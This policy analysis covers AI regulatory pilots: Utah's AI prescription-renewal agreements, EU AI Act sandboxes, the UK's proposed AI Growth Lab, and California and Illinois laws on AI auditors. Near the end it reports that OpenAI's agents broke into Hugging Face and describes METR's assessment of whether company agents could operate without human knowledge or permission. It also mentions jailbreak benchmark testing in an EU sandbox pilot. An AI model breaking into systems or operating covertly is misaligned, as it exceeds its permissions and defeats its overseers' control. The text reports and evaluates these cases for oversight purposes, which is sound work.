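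The state was right that suspension would have prevented little harm while doctors were approving everything. But the state did not say in its reply what level of agreement would allow the AI to act first, the decision the Board had most reason to worry about. The results published in May also partly supported the Board. Doctors wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in 9 per cent of the cases the AI would have renewed, which is a lot for a supposedly routine task.

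Other critics made related arguments:

- Public Citizen, a consumer group, wrote in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewal is not low-risk administrative work, because a patient's condition may have changed or tests may be overdue. It cited an article in the New England Journal of Medicine by Sara Gerke and colleagues, who described the pilot in their title as "Autonomous AI Managing Patient Care".
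- The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the Board in June to push for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.
- Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, wrote in JAMA Health Forum that the agreement was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warned of scope creep, in which a company makes large changes to a tool that regulators have already accepted, with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

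A Stanford page on the JAMA article, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), also describes the pilot's safeguards as meaningful, and the state lists Mello as a healthcare AI adviser. Her point about scope creep is the hardest for Utah to answer. Doctronic's founders hope to add new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, and told Fierce Healthcare they would like to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss. Evidence about renewing lisinopril would be of little use in evaluating either addition.

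### How much should the AI know about a patient?

Doctronic's critics wanted the AI to have a patient's full health record before renewing any prescription. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full record also includes test results, diagnoses and doctors' notes. It might show that the patient's kidneys are failing or that a specialist stopped the drug last month.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered three options. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. Under Option B, Doctronic would have to recommend one or the other on the first or second visit, but a patient could decline both and give a reason. Option C would change nothing.

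The office chose B because ordinary renewals often happen without a full record, for instance when a covering doctor approves a queue of requests or a pharmacist gives an emergency refill. It also cited an estimate that 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude the people who have the most to gain.

The office openly acknowledges in the memo that this comparison is weak. A doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them, while the AI has only a text conversation. The office also admits that a full record is most useful for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

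The memo answers that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory tests. But the list, in Schedule C, includes metformin, several statins and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and the memo's own examples of useful test results include kidney function for metformin, liver enzymes for statins and thyroid tests. Its last section also proposes requiring laboratory results before Doctronic can renew apixaban or chlorthalidone, a diuretic, both also on the list. It would have been better to require a record or an appointment for those drugs and apply Option B to the rest.

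The memo moved partly in that direction. For apixaban and two similar drugs, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before every renewal, limiting the first supply to 30 days, and having patients see a doctor at around day 90. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a doctor by day 60 and then every three months.

### What the dispute changed

Utah and Doctronic removed two drugs from the list. One was flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, which the memo had singled out after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. The other was butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and removed several drugs, so the Board's doctors found at least one risk that the earlier review had missed or accepted.

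The Board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals before approval. The presentation to the Board also lists stronger requirements on health records, clearer terms on liability and independent checks of the data Doctronic reports. According to the FAQ, companies can no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and outside evaluators approved by the AI office will vet new proposals. Their independence will depend on who pays them and what they can publish.

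These mostly procedural changes are the pilot's clearest results so far. Utah learned that it should involve the licensing board before launch, read a company's terms of service, and count cases separately for each type of drug. It could have learned all three without giving the AI any autonomy.

### Four more pilots

Utah's later agreements have stricter tests than Doctronic's. The table draws on the FAQ and a briefing from the Utah Department of Commerce.

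| Company | What the AI does | Published test for moving beyond advance review |
|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants | More than 98 per cent agreement on 250 requests |
| August AI | Renews existing prescriptions | Benchmarks in its agreement |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes creams and gels | At least 95 per cent agreement and no missed hard stops, over hundreds of cases |
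| Expect Fitness | Assesses patients and guides physical therapy exercises | None given in the FAQ |

Legion's AI cannot renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. It must pass a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. However, TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent reviews are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day is eight hours, a suicidal patient could wait three working days to join the queue.

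Once Legion has handled its first 250 requests, doctors review the next 1,000 after the fact, and agreement must exceed 99 per cent before the pilot moves on to sampling. Doctronic's results would fail Legion's first test whether its agreement rate is taken as 91 or 97 per cent. They would pass Nolla's test on agreement only at the higher figure. A pilot agreement therefore has to specify both whose opinion counts and the required score.

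Legion's first test also depends partly on luck. To score above 98 per cent on 250 requests, a system can have at most four disagreements. A system whose true agreement rate is 97 per cent would pass about one time in eight, while one with a true rate of 98.5 per cent would fail about one time in three. The second test, on 1,000 requests, will catch many of the systems that passed by luck, but by then those systems will be sending renewals before a doctor sees them.

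In October 2026 Utah announced three new pilots, covering prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) describes contracts under which University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others will test tools and report back.

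*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's pilot is the first in which AI can issue an initial prescription. The service starts at $4.99 a month. In the first stage, two independent Utah doctors must approve every prescription, which avoids the lopsided second reviews in Doctronic's results. The AI can prescribe only low-risk topical treatments. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

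Counting missed hard stops separately is a good idea, because one missed pregnancy matters more than several disagreements about which cream to use. But the rule of three applies here too, and the sample includes only the patients who should trigger a stop. If ten of Nolla's first 300 patients should trigger one and the AI catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Nolla could get better evidence before treating anyone by testing the system on a few thousand invented patients, with the reasons for stopping worded in many different ways.

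### After the first year

Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, which the company had to request at least 30 days before the term ended, but the FAQ says the office can grant a participant up to two extensions. The FAQ, which also covers October's new pilots, says the office would have to decide on any continuation of Doctronic's pilot, and it does not announce a decision.

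Extending the pilot to collect missing evidence would be easier to justify than extending it to give the AI more freedom. Doctronic was still in phase 1 when the state published the May results, so at least five of the pilot's 12 months had been spent testing the system with a doctor reviewing its decisions. If the agreement has ended, Doctronic must give the state a final report within 30 days, including any harm to users, complaints and legal action.

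Utah has about 40 new proposals to consider, and the presentation included a request for the Medical Licensing Board to help evaluate them. Other states are building similar schemes, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* names Arizona, Texas and Wyoming. If these states copy Utah's agreements, they should copy the ones with Nolla or Legion rather than the original one with Doctronic.

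### Licensing an AI like a doctor

Utah's officials are considering what might replace one-off agreements. Their presentation lists four ideas: AI that works under a doctor's supervision, approval based on clinical trials, monitoring throughout a product's life, and a licence modelled on a doctor's. Under the licensing idea, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would supervise it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then police it as it polices doctors. According to TechTarget, Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has also argued in Health Affairs for a licensing framework. He wants common standards for deciding when an AI is ready to practise, like those the medical profession developed to protect patients from unproven practitioners.

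The comparison with doctors works well for supervision, because a new doctor treats patients under close watch and gains independence gradually, as the AI does in Utah's phases. A licence would also apply the same standards to every company, while Utah now negotiates a separate test with each one.

A medical exam needs to test only a small part of what a doctor knows, because people who answer hard questions correctly usually have ordinary good sense too. An AI may pass the same exam and still misread a patient who describes a symptom in an unusual way. An exam for AI would therefore need many more easy questions, worded in many more ways.

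Doctors also change slowly, and each one treats a limited number of patients, whereas a fault in a new version of an AI can affect every patient at once. A licence would therefore need something like the change plans that the FDA can approve for medical devices. Regulators could also run the new version on thousands of old cases before it treats anyone, which they can't do with a doctor.

Discipline is the least tested part of the idea. An AI has no livelihood to lose, as a careless doctor does, so the penalty must fall on the company or on the doctor whose name is on the prescription. In Doctronic's pilot, the licensing division agreed not to enforce its main rules against either the company or the doctor for authorised renewals. Utah is therefore trying out a version of the residency, but it isn't learning how to enforce rules for a licensed AI. Rehearsing its response to a serious error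 in one of the current pilots would at least make the state decide whom to investigate and what records it would need.

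## Sandboxes under the EU AI Act and the UK's proposed AI Growth Lab

Utah negotiates a separate agreement for each of its AI trials, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have a regulatory sandbox for AI. In October 2025 the UK government proposed another kind of standing scheme, the AI Growth Lab, which would temporarily change laws that prevent companies from using AI.

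The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must show that the system meets those requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. Most companies can do this themselves, but some products need an outside assessor (a notified body). Because the Act requires little prior approval that a sandbox could waive, a European sandbox mainly offers advice from the regulator and a record that may help the company later.

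### From the sandbox plan to the exit report

If a start-up has built software that ranks job applicants and isn't sure how much bias testing the EU AI Act requires, it can apply to its national sandbox. The European Commission adopted common rules for these sandboxes on 10 November 2026, and Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026) reproduces their explanatory preamble. Regulators should consider how novel the system is, whether it serves the public interest, and how much they will learn from the project. Small companies take part for free unless exceptional costs arise, while larger ones may have to pay what their participation costs the regulator.

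Choosing projects partly for what regulators can learn from them is a good idea. The Singapore and UK finance schemes relied on volunteers with fairly mature products, whereas a regulator using this criterion could pick a system because it raises a hard question.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI* sets out Article 57, which governs what happens next. The start-up and the regulator agree a sandbox plan, covering the objectives, conditions, methods and timetable. The regulator then advises on the requirements and helps to identify risks. If testing reveals a serious risk that the start-up cannot reduce, the regulator can suspend the test or end the company's participation. Afterwards the regulator writes an exit report on what the two of them did and learned.

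Notified bodies and regulators must take the exit report "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". But under the November rules, leaving a sandbox does not count as approval or create a legal presumption that the system complies. A notified body might decide not to repeat a bias test that the report describes well. The hiring start-up, however, would normally assess its own software, with no outside assessor to persuade. Its report would matter mainly if a regulator investigated the product later, and by then an update might have made the findings out of date.

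If the start-up follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, no authority can fine it for breaking the AI Act in the sandbox. The same applies to other laws if the regulators responsible for them helped supervise the project and gave guidance. The start-up must still pay for any damage it causes to others.

Immunity from fines under the AI Act has limited value in a sandbox, because most of the Act's requirements apply only once a system is on the market, and sandbox testing comes before that. Immunity from data protection fines would be more useful, since data protection law applies as soon as a company processes personal data, even during development. But that immunity is more legally doubtful, because other parts of the AI Act leave the powers of data protection authorities intact.

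Article 59 relaxes a rule more directly by letting a company in a sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if it is building AI for certain public interests, such as health, energy or transport. The company must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be good enough. This could ease the shortage of realistic test data that most participants in Singapore's pilot reported.

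Outsiders may learn little about individual projects. The regulator can publish an exit report only if the company agrees, and even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read it. If ten companies take part and the three with the worst results refuse, the published reports will make the sandbox look more successful than it was. Regulators must also produce annual reports on incidents, lessons and possible changes to the Act. These could fill the gap, but regulators can choose to publish only abstracts of them.

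### Testing on real people

A company can also test a high-risk system in real conditions without joining a sandbox. activeMind.legal's *Article 60* gives the conditions for this route, which is quicker but comes with less help.

| | In a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The regulator selects the company and agrees a plan | The company submits a plan for approval |
| If the regulator doesn't reply | No agreed plan, so no test | Approval after 30 days, unless national law rules this out |
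| Length | No fixed limit in Article 57 | Six months, plus six more if the company explains why |
| Records | Exit report and the regulator's annual report | Registration, and final outcomes sent to the regulator |
| Protection from AI Act fines | Yes, on conditions | None in Article 60 |

Approval by silence suits companies, but it means an understaffed regulator will approve plans it has not read. The regulator can still demand information and make unannounced inspections after the test begins.

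The company normally has to register the test in an EU database. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9 Information to be submitted upon the registration* lists an identification number and the company's contact details among the required entries. Tests in law enforcement and migration go into a section that the public cannot see.

People must also agree to take part. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* requires the company to explain the purpose of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their data. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved.

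The hiring start-up would have difficulty relying on consent. Job applicants may agree because they fear that refusing will count against them, in which case their consent isn't free. If many refuse, those who remain may differ from ordinary applicants, and the test will be less useful for judging how the software treats everyone else.

Article 60 also requires that staff can reverse or disregard the system's output. An employer can overrule a low ranking before it fills the job, but it can't easily do so once another candidate has been hired. The safest design is shadow running, in which the software ranks candidates but recruiters decide without seeing the rankings. This could check for bias in the rankings but would not show whether recruiters trust the software too much.

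### The deadlines after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published on 24 July 2026, gave member states another year to set up a sandbox. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires each state to have one in operation by 2 August 2027. A state can share a sandbox with other states or join an existing one that offers equivalent coverage.

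Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk requirements: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the original timetable, the stand-alone rules would have taken effect on the same day as the sandbox deadline. Companies will now have at least four months between the two. But if a sandbox opens on its deadline, a start-up that enters that day for a six-month project will leave after the rules have begun to apply.

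The amendments also extended real-world testing outside sandboxes to AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. For machinery, vehicles and some other products, each member state can decide whether to allow such tests under its own framework, but it must first notify the Commission of that framework. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the extended provisions.

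The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, may also open an EU-level sandbox. It would cover systems that the office supervises directly, mainly those whose maker also built the underlying model and those that are part of very large online platforms.

Few states were ready for the original deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a sandbox running, five other states were setting one up, and 16 had given no information. Spain's sandbox has since finished.

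### Spain's twelve systems

Spain started its sandbox before the Act required one. *The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call* (2024) invited companies with high-risk systems to apply between 23 December 2024 and 23 January 2025. The sandbox opened in April 2025 with twelve systems from Spanish companies, and the government announced in June 2026 that it had ended.

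AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, describes the sandbox as an environment for testing systems in real conditions before launch, but the help it lists is training and consulting. Spain's experience is therefore better evidence about how companies understand the rules than about how well their systems work.

The main product was a set of 16 non-binding guides, which AESIA published in December 2025. According to the OECD, they comprise two introductory guides, a series on specific requirements, and a checklist manual for companies to assess themselves. Participants, technical advisers, regulators and an expert group all contributed. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, presents the guides as practical help for companies while official technical standards are still being prepared.

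This is a useful result from twelve systems, because a company that struggles with a requirement can show the regulator which explanation is missing from the guides. The guides may still not work for a company without consultants. Spain could test the checklist by giving it to two teams that know the same system and comparing their answers. If one team decides the system complies and the other finds five failures, the checklist is unreliable, even if the original participants found it helpful.

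### One pilot of a testing framework

The EU also funds EUSAIR, which coordinates sandbox pilots across member states. In one pilot, researchers in Luxembourg tried out part of an open-source framework for technical testing. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework and the pilot.

Testing tools produce results in different formats. One tool might report the percentage of attacks that succeed, while a governance checklist gives yes-or-no answers. A regulator with 20 exit reports would struggle to compare them. The Configurator is meant to solve this by letting testers choose tools from a catalogue, storing the results in a common format and producing reports for different readers. It had ten integrated tools at the time of the paper.

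The researchers derived 11 requirements for such a framework from the Act, talks with regulators and their own experience as testers. The pilot covered only some of them.

| Requirements | In the pilot |
|---|---|
| Work with outside tools; show each kind of user a suitable view; generate reports automatically | Partly tried |
| Tailor tests to each case; keep the core open source; accept plug-ins; run on the company's own machines; limit access by role | Not tried |
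| Store all results in a shared format | Used for the pilot's results |
| Keep a log that reveals tampering | No logs generated |
| Protect the framework from attack | Depends partly on the host's own security |

The pilot tested a chatbot from an Italian start-up that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments, which European law requires before some risky uses of personal data. Users answer its questions in English, French or Italian. The EUSAIR consortium stood in for the regulator, so the pilot did not test how a real authority would handle the evidence.

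Testers ran two tests outside the Configurator and then imported the results. One was StrongReject, a public benchmark that measures whether a model resists prompts designed to make it break its rules. The other, written for this pilot, checked how well the chatbot completed assessments with different underlying models and in different languages.

On the first StrongReject run, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded. The start-up added safeguards, and a second run showed an "observable improvement". The sandbox thus served its purpose of letting the start-up fix a weakness before launch. EUSAIR attached the framework's report to its official exit report. But Buscemi and colleagues give neither success rate, so readers can't tell whether the fix stopped most of the attacks or only a few.

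Even with those figures, running the same benchmark twice would not show whether the chatbot had become safer in general. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed at first and 10 succeed after the fix, the developers may have only blocked the attacks they had seen. To find out, testers would need to keep back another 100 attacks until the end. They should also repeat the ordinary writing test, since a chatbot with stricter safeguards might refuse to discuss criminal records or health data, which often come up in these assessments.

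The pilot provides even less evidence about whether the Configurator serves its main purpose, which is to let regulators compare results from different companies and testers, because it covered only one engagement. In a better trial, two teams would separately test the same three or four systems, and a regulator who had seen only the reports would rank the systems by risk using each set. If the two sets led to different rankings, the shared format would not have made the results comparable.

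The researchers also acknowledge that the language model that writes the first profile of each system sometimes gets the sector wrong, and they have not measured how often. They point out that companies can influence which tests are run, so a company can make its product look good by leaving out a test it would fail. The Configurator records the choice of tests, so a regulator can at least see what is missing. In the pilot, technical, legal and subject experts interpreted the same results differently, and changing the data format would not resolve those differences.

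### Do these sandboxes test systems or give advice?

Experts disagree about what an AI Act sandbox is mainly for. Some see it as a forum for legal advice, because the Act's incentives concern compliance and a company can get a real-world test elsewhere. FARI (2025), a Brussels AI institute, argues that the sandboxes should focus on systems that the Act regulates, since they exist largely to help with compliance. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes a process for examining new and complex legal questions, with real-world testing as an option.

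Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, argue that sandboxes need more than legal supervision. They cite Article 58 of the EU AI Act, under which sandboxes must help to develop tools for "testing, benchmarking, assessing and explaining" AI systems. They distinguish a core sandbox, which offers legal guidance, from an extended one, which adds technical tests. They accept that a company with existing test results may need only the legal guidance.

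Article 58 is weaker support than they suggest, because a regulator can help develop testing tools without using them on every participant. The November 2026 rules fit this reading, since they encourage but do not require regulators to provide testing facilities or refer companies to them. Each state can therefore decide how much testing to do.

That freedom means exit reports can describe very different work. One company's report might cover three meetings about the meaning of "high-risk", and another's might cover thousands of adversarial prompts, yet Article 57 requires assessors to treat both positively. The reports should state prominently who ran which tests, on which version of the system, so that readers can tell whether the system was evaluated or only discussed.

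### Staff, coordination and willing companies

The choice between advice and testing affects how many people a regulator needs. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues expect a regulator to manage a core sandbox alone, but an extended one needs technical experts, on staff or under contract. They divide the process into 29 activities, from advice before the application to monitoring afterwards. The Act requires states to provide enough resources, and the November rules allow regulators to limit the number of participants to what they can handle. A small state whose regulator has few staff and no engineers might do better to share a sandbox than to run its own.

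Coordination is difficult because a single product can fall under several laws. The hiring software would probably involve the data protection authority and perhaps an equality body, as well as the AI regulator. If one of them does not take part, the start-up gets no protection from fines under that authority's law. Regulators in different countries may also give different advice about the same product. The November rules are meant to limit this through common templates and recognition of results across borders, but regulators using the same template may still disagree about how much bias is acceptable.

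Much remains undecided in Germany's preparations. In April, ZEVEDI (2026), a German centre for research on digital technology, reported on a pilot project and left open which functions the sandbox should have. It also called for clearer ways to pass lessons to policymakers and raised the need for measures against market distortion, which could arise if a few companies get free advice that their competitors do not.

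Companies have several reasons to stay out of a sandbox. Taking part doesn't lead to approval, and companies remain liable for harm. They also have to discuss their product's faults with an authority that may later police it. The Omnibus has made joining less urgent by delaying the high-risk requirements. A company that is confident about its product may prefer the route outside the sandbox, where the regulator has 30 days to object.

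Small companies have the most to gain from a sandbox, since the advice is free and they often can't afford specialist lawyers. Spain filled twelve places by offering this advice. A sandbox full of small companies would be worthwhile, but it would not teach regulators much about the largest developers, whose systems reach far more people.

### The UK's AI Growth Lab

European sandboxes help companies comply with existing law, while the AI Growth Lab that the UK government proposed in October 2025 would allow changes to the law during a trial. A company whose product conflicts with a rule could receive a bespoke licence that modifies the rule for a limited time and sets conditions for using the product in a real market. Utah's agreements are similar, but the Growth Lab could modify national statutes across many sectors.

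The UK government named healthcare, professional services, transport and advanced manufacturing as early candidates for the AI Growth Lab. It proposed running the scheme either through a central body or through a lead regulator for each trial. The supervisor could stop a trial if the company broke its conditions or the risks became unacceptable, and the company might also face a fine. Trials would not be allowed to relax some protections, including consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' rights and intellectual property.

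A trial of this kind could produce evidence unavailable from a European sandbox. Suppose the law requires a qualified professional to check every routine property contract. A Growth Lab licence might let an AI system approve the simplest contracts alone for a year, while other firms keep the professional check. The supervisor could then compare errors, costs and complaints. A sandbox that only gives advice would confirm that the law requires the check, but not show whether clients are worse off without it.

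The same example shows the main difficulty with the list of protections. Parliament may have required the professional's check to protect people buying a home. If so, the Growth Lab can't relax it as long as it counts as consumer protection, and the promise to preserve consumer protection would mean little if the check were treated as mere procedure. Many of the rules that obstruct AI require a person to check or sign something, and most of them exist to protect someone. The government would have to settle which rules are off limits before it issues licences, rather than argue about each one with a company that is waiting to start.

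The Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors, objected on related grounds in its response, saying that the rules governing lawyers reflect safeguards Parliament considered vital, and that the main obstacles to using AI are uncertainty, cost, data and skills, not the burden of regulation. If that is right, many law firms need the kind of advice Spain gave its twelve participants, and suspending a rule would not help them. A regulator can already give that advice, as the FCA does in AI Live Testing.

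Parliamentary control is also in dispute. The UK published the plan as a call for evidence rather than a bill, and ministers would need new powers from Parliament to modify statutes in this way. The government also wanted a faster way to make successful changes permanent, which the FDA lacked for Pre-Cert. But this would let ministers turn the results of a few volunteers' trials into law for everyone, with less scrutiny than a new statute normally gets. A reasonable compromise would let ministers extend a trial quickly but require publication of the trial's data, followed by a full vote, before they remove the rule permanently.

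## State laws on independent AI verifiers in California and Illinois

In 2026, California and Illinois passed laws on the outside auditors who check AI companies, without first testing the rules in a pilot. The nearest thing to a trial was a few voluntary evaluations at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The UK's Growth Lab, by contrast, would test a change to the law before making it permanent.

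### From private regulators to approved auditors

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete on price and method, and the government could withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients didn't achieve the required results.

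Competition helps only if the government can measure the results. Suppose two private regulators charge half the usual price, one because it has better software and the other because it skips most of the checks. The government can tell them apart by comparing accidents among their clients, but if disasters are rare, it may have nothing to compare for years. Until then it has to judge the regulators' methods, which it had hoped to leave to the market.

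California's SB 813 was originally close to this model. The official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill changed considerably before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

| | First version, 2025 | Enacted version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private body | The Attorney General, for three years at a time | The Government Operations Agency |
| What the private body does | Certifies AI models and applications, and can withdraw the certificate | Assesses risks, with no state-backed certificate |
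| What a developer gains in court | A presumption that it took reasonable care | Evidence that the court can weigh |

The presumption would have helped developers, because anyone injured by a certified product would have had to overcome it to win. It would also have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Lawmakers had dropped it by January 2026. A version from the middle of the year, which the California State Assembly analysed, directed a new state commission to develop standards for AI audits, including an "advanced safety standard" separate from legal compliance.

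In August lawmakers removed the commission and its duty to write standards. The bill then passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to none, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups may identify suitable standards, but California has committed to approving auditors before it knows what a good audit contains.

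### What SB 813 offers

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must have application requirements, approval criteria and a procedure for suspending or removing independent verification organisations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. The agency has no deadline for approving an IVO, although Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that the state must certify IVOs by that date.

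The agency must consider at least four things about an applicant:

- whether it can assess an AI system's risks and identify the metrics and methods behind the assessment
- whether its staff have enough technical expertise
- whether it manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the company it assesses

Applicants must also list the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, but the minimum criteria do not require evidence that those methods work. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report but does not address the more common problem that an auditor who finds too many faults may lose next year's contract.

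No developer has to use an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court might well have considered such an audit anyway. The other benefits are commercial, such as reassuring customers and insurers. An audit could also hurt a developer that ignores a fault listed in the report.

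Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, funding and any changes to its application. It does not have to report how many audits it did, how many faults it found or whether the systems it examined later caused harm. The agency will need this information to tell careful IVOs from lax ones.

### A register of auditors from 2029

The companion law, AB 1405, applies to anyone who sells a "covered AI audit", which examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct such an audit without registering with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

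Registration is closer to a business listing than to a licence. The auditor pays a fee, describes its services and supplies its standard procedure, but takes no exam. Only an auditor that makes claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods must explain the basis for those claims.

The rules for the audit itself are stricter. An auditor cannot examine its own earlier work and must keep its evidence for ten years. Its report must list any parts of the audit it didn't complete and any important gaps in its access. This is a good requirement, because a finding of no faults means little if the company withheld half its records. However, the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

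An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

Licensed accountants can meet most of the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. These provisions make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market. The firms have long experience with independence rules but would have to hire people who can test a language model.

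The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost the agency $5 million to $10 million a year to run. Fees cannot exceed the cost of running the register. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered a $5 million annual cost, each would pay $100,000 a year, which could exclude small specialist firms.

AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but does not itself set a technical standard for audits.

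### The audit duty in Illinois

California regulates AI auditors but lets developers decide whether to hire one. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

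*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which offered input on the bill, explains that developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it each year. The law sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Published results would let outsiders compare audits in Illinois, which California's laws do not guarantee.

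Finding auditors may be harder. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the statute describes a profession that does not exist, which is only a slight exaggeration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has relevant experience, but its standard policy is not to take payment for such assessments (METR, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute also tests these models, but it is a government body and does not sell annual audits.

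If the law requires AI developers to buy audits, more firms may start offering them. But the first auditors will have no track record to be judged on, and their customers will be the developers they audit.

Virginia's legislature is moving more cautiously and has told a commission to study IVO licensing and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027. A study can compare possible licensing rules, but it will not show whether auditors can do the work unless it includes some audits.

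### What outside evaluators have managed so far

Two METR projects in 2026 give some idea of what an audit of a frontier developer would involve. The first was the investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, two weeks before Newsom signed the California laws. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the second, a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside four companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission.

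| | OpenAI investigation | Four-company pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | METR |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages and file fragments, but no use of the main model | The most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information about use and monitoring |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits | One-month assessment window |
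| Cost | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model usage from OpenAI | No figure in METR's summary |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Companies could redact non-public information or withdraw silently, but could not veto the report |

The OpenAI investigation shows how much a fixed timetable can affect the result. OpenAI originally invited the researchers for two days. For the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler and broader search. Each return visit led them to revise and expand the report substantially. A two-day audit would have relied on less than a quarter of the transcripts, all chosen by the company under investigation.

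The researchers also checked whether the records were complete. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. An IVO could use the same method wherever a company keeps two separate records of the same events.

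The $400,000 bought AI analysis, because three people could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). Few small auditors could afford about $67,000 a day. OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the usage and raised the limits on how fast the researchers could run the model, so it also influenced how much work they could do.

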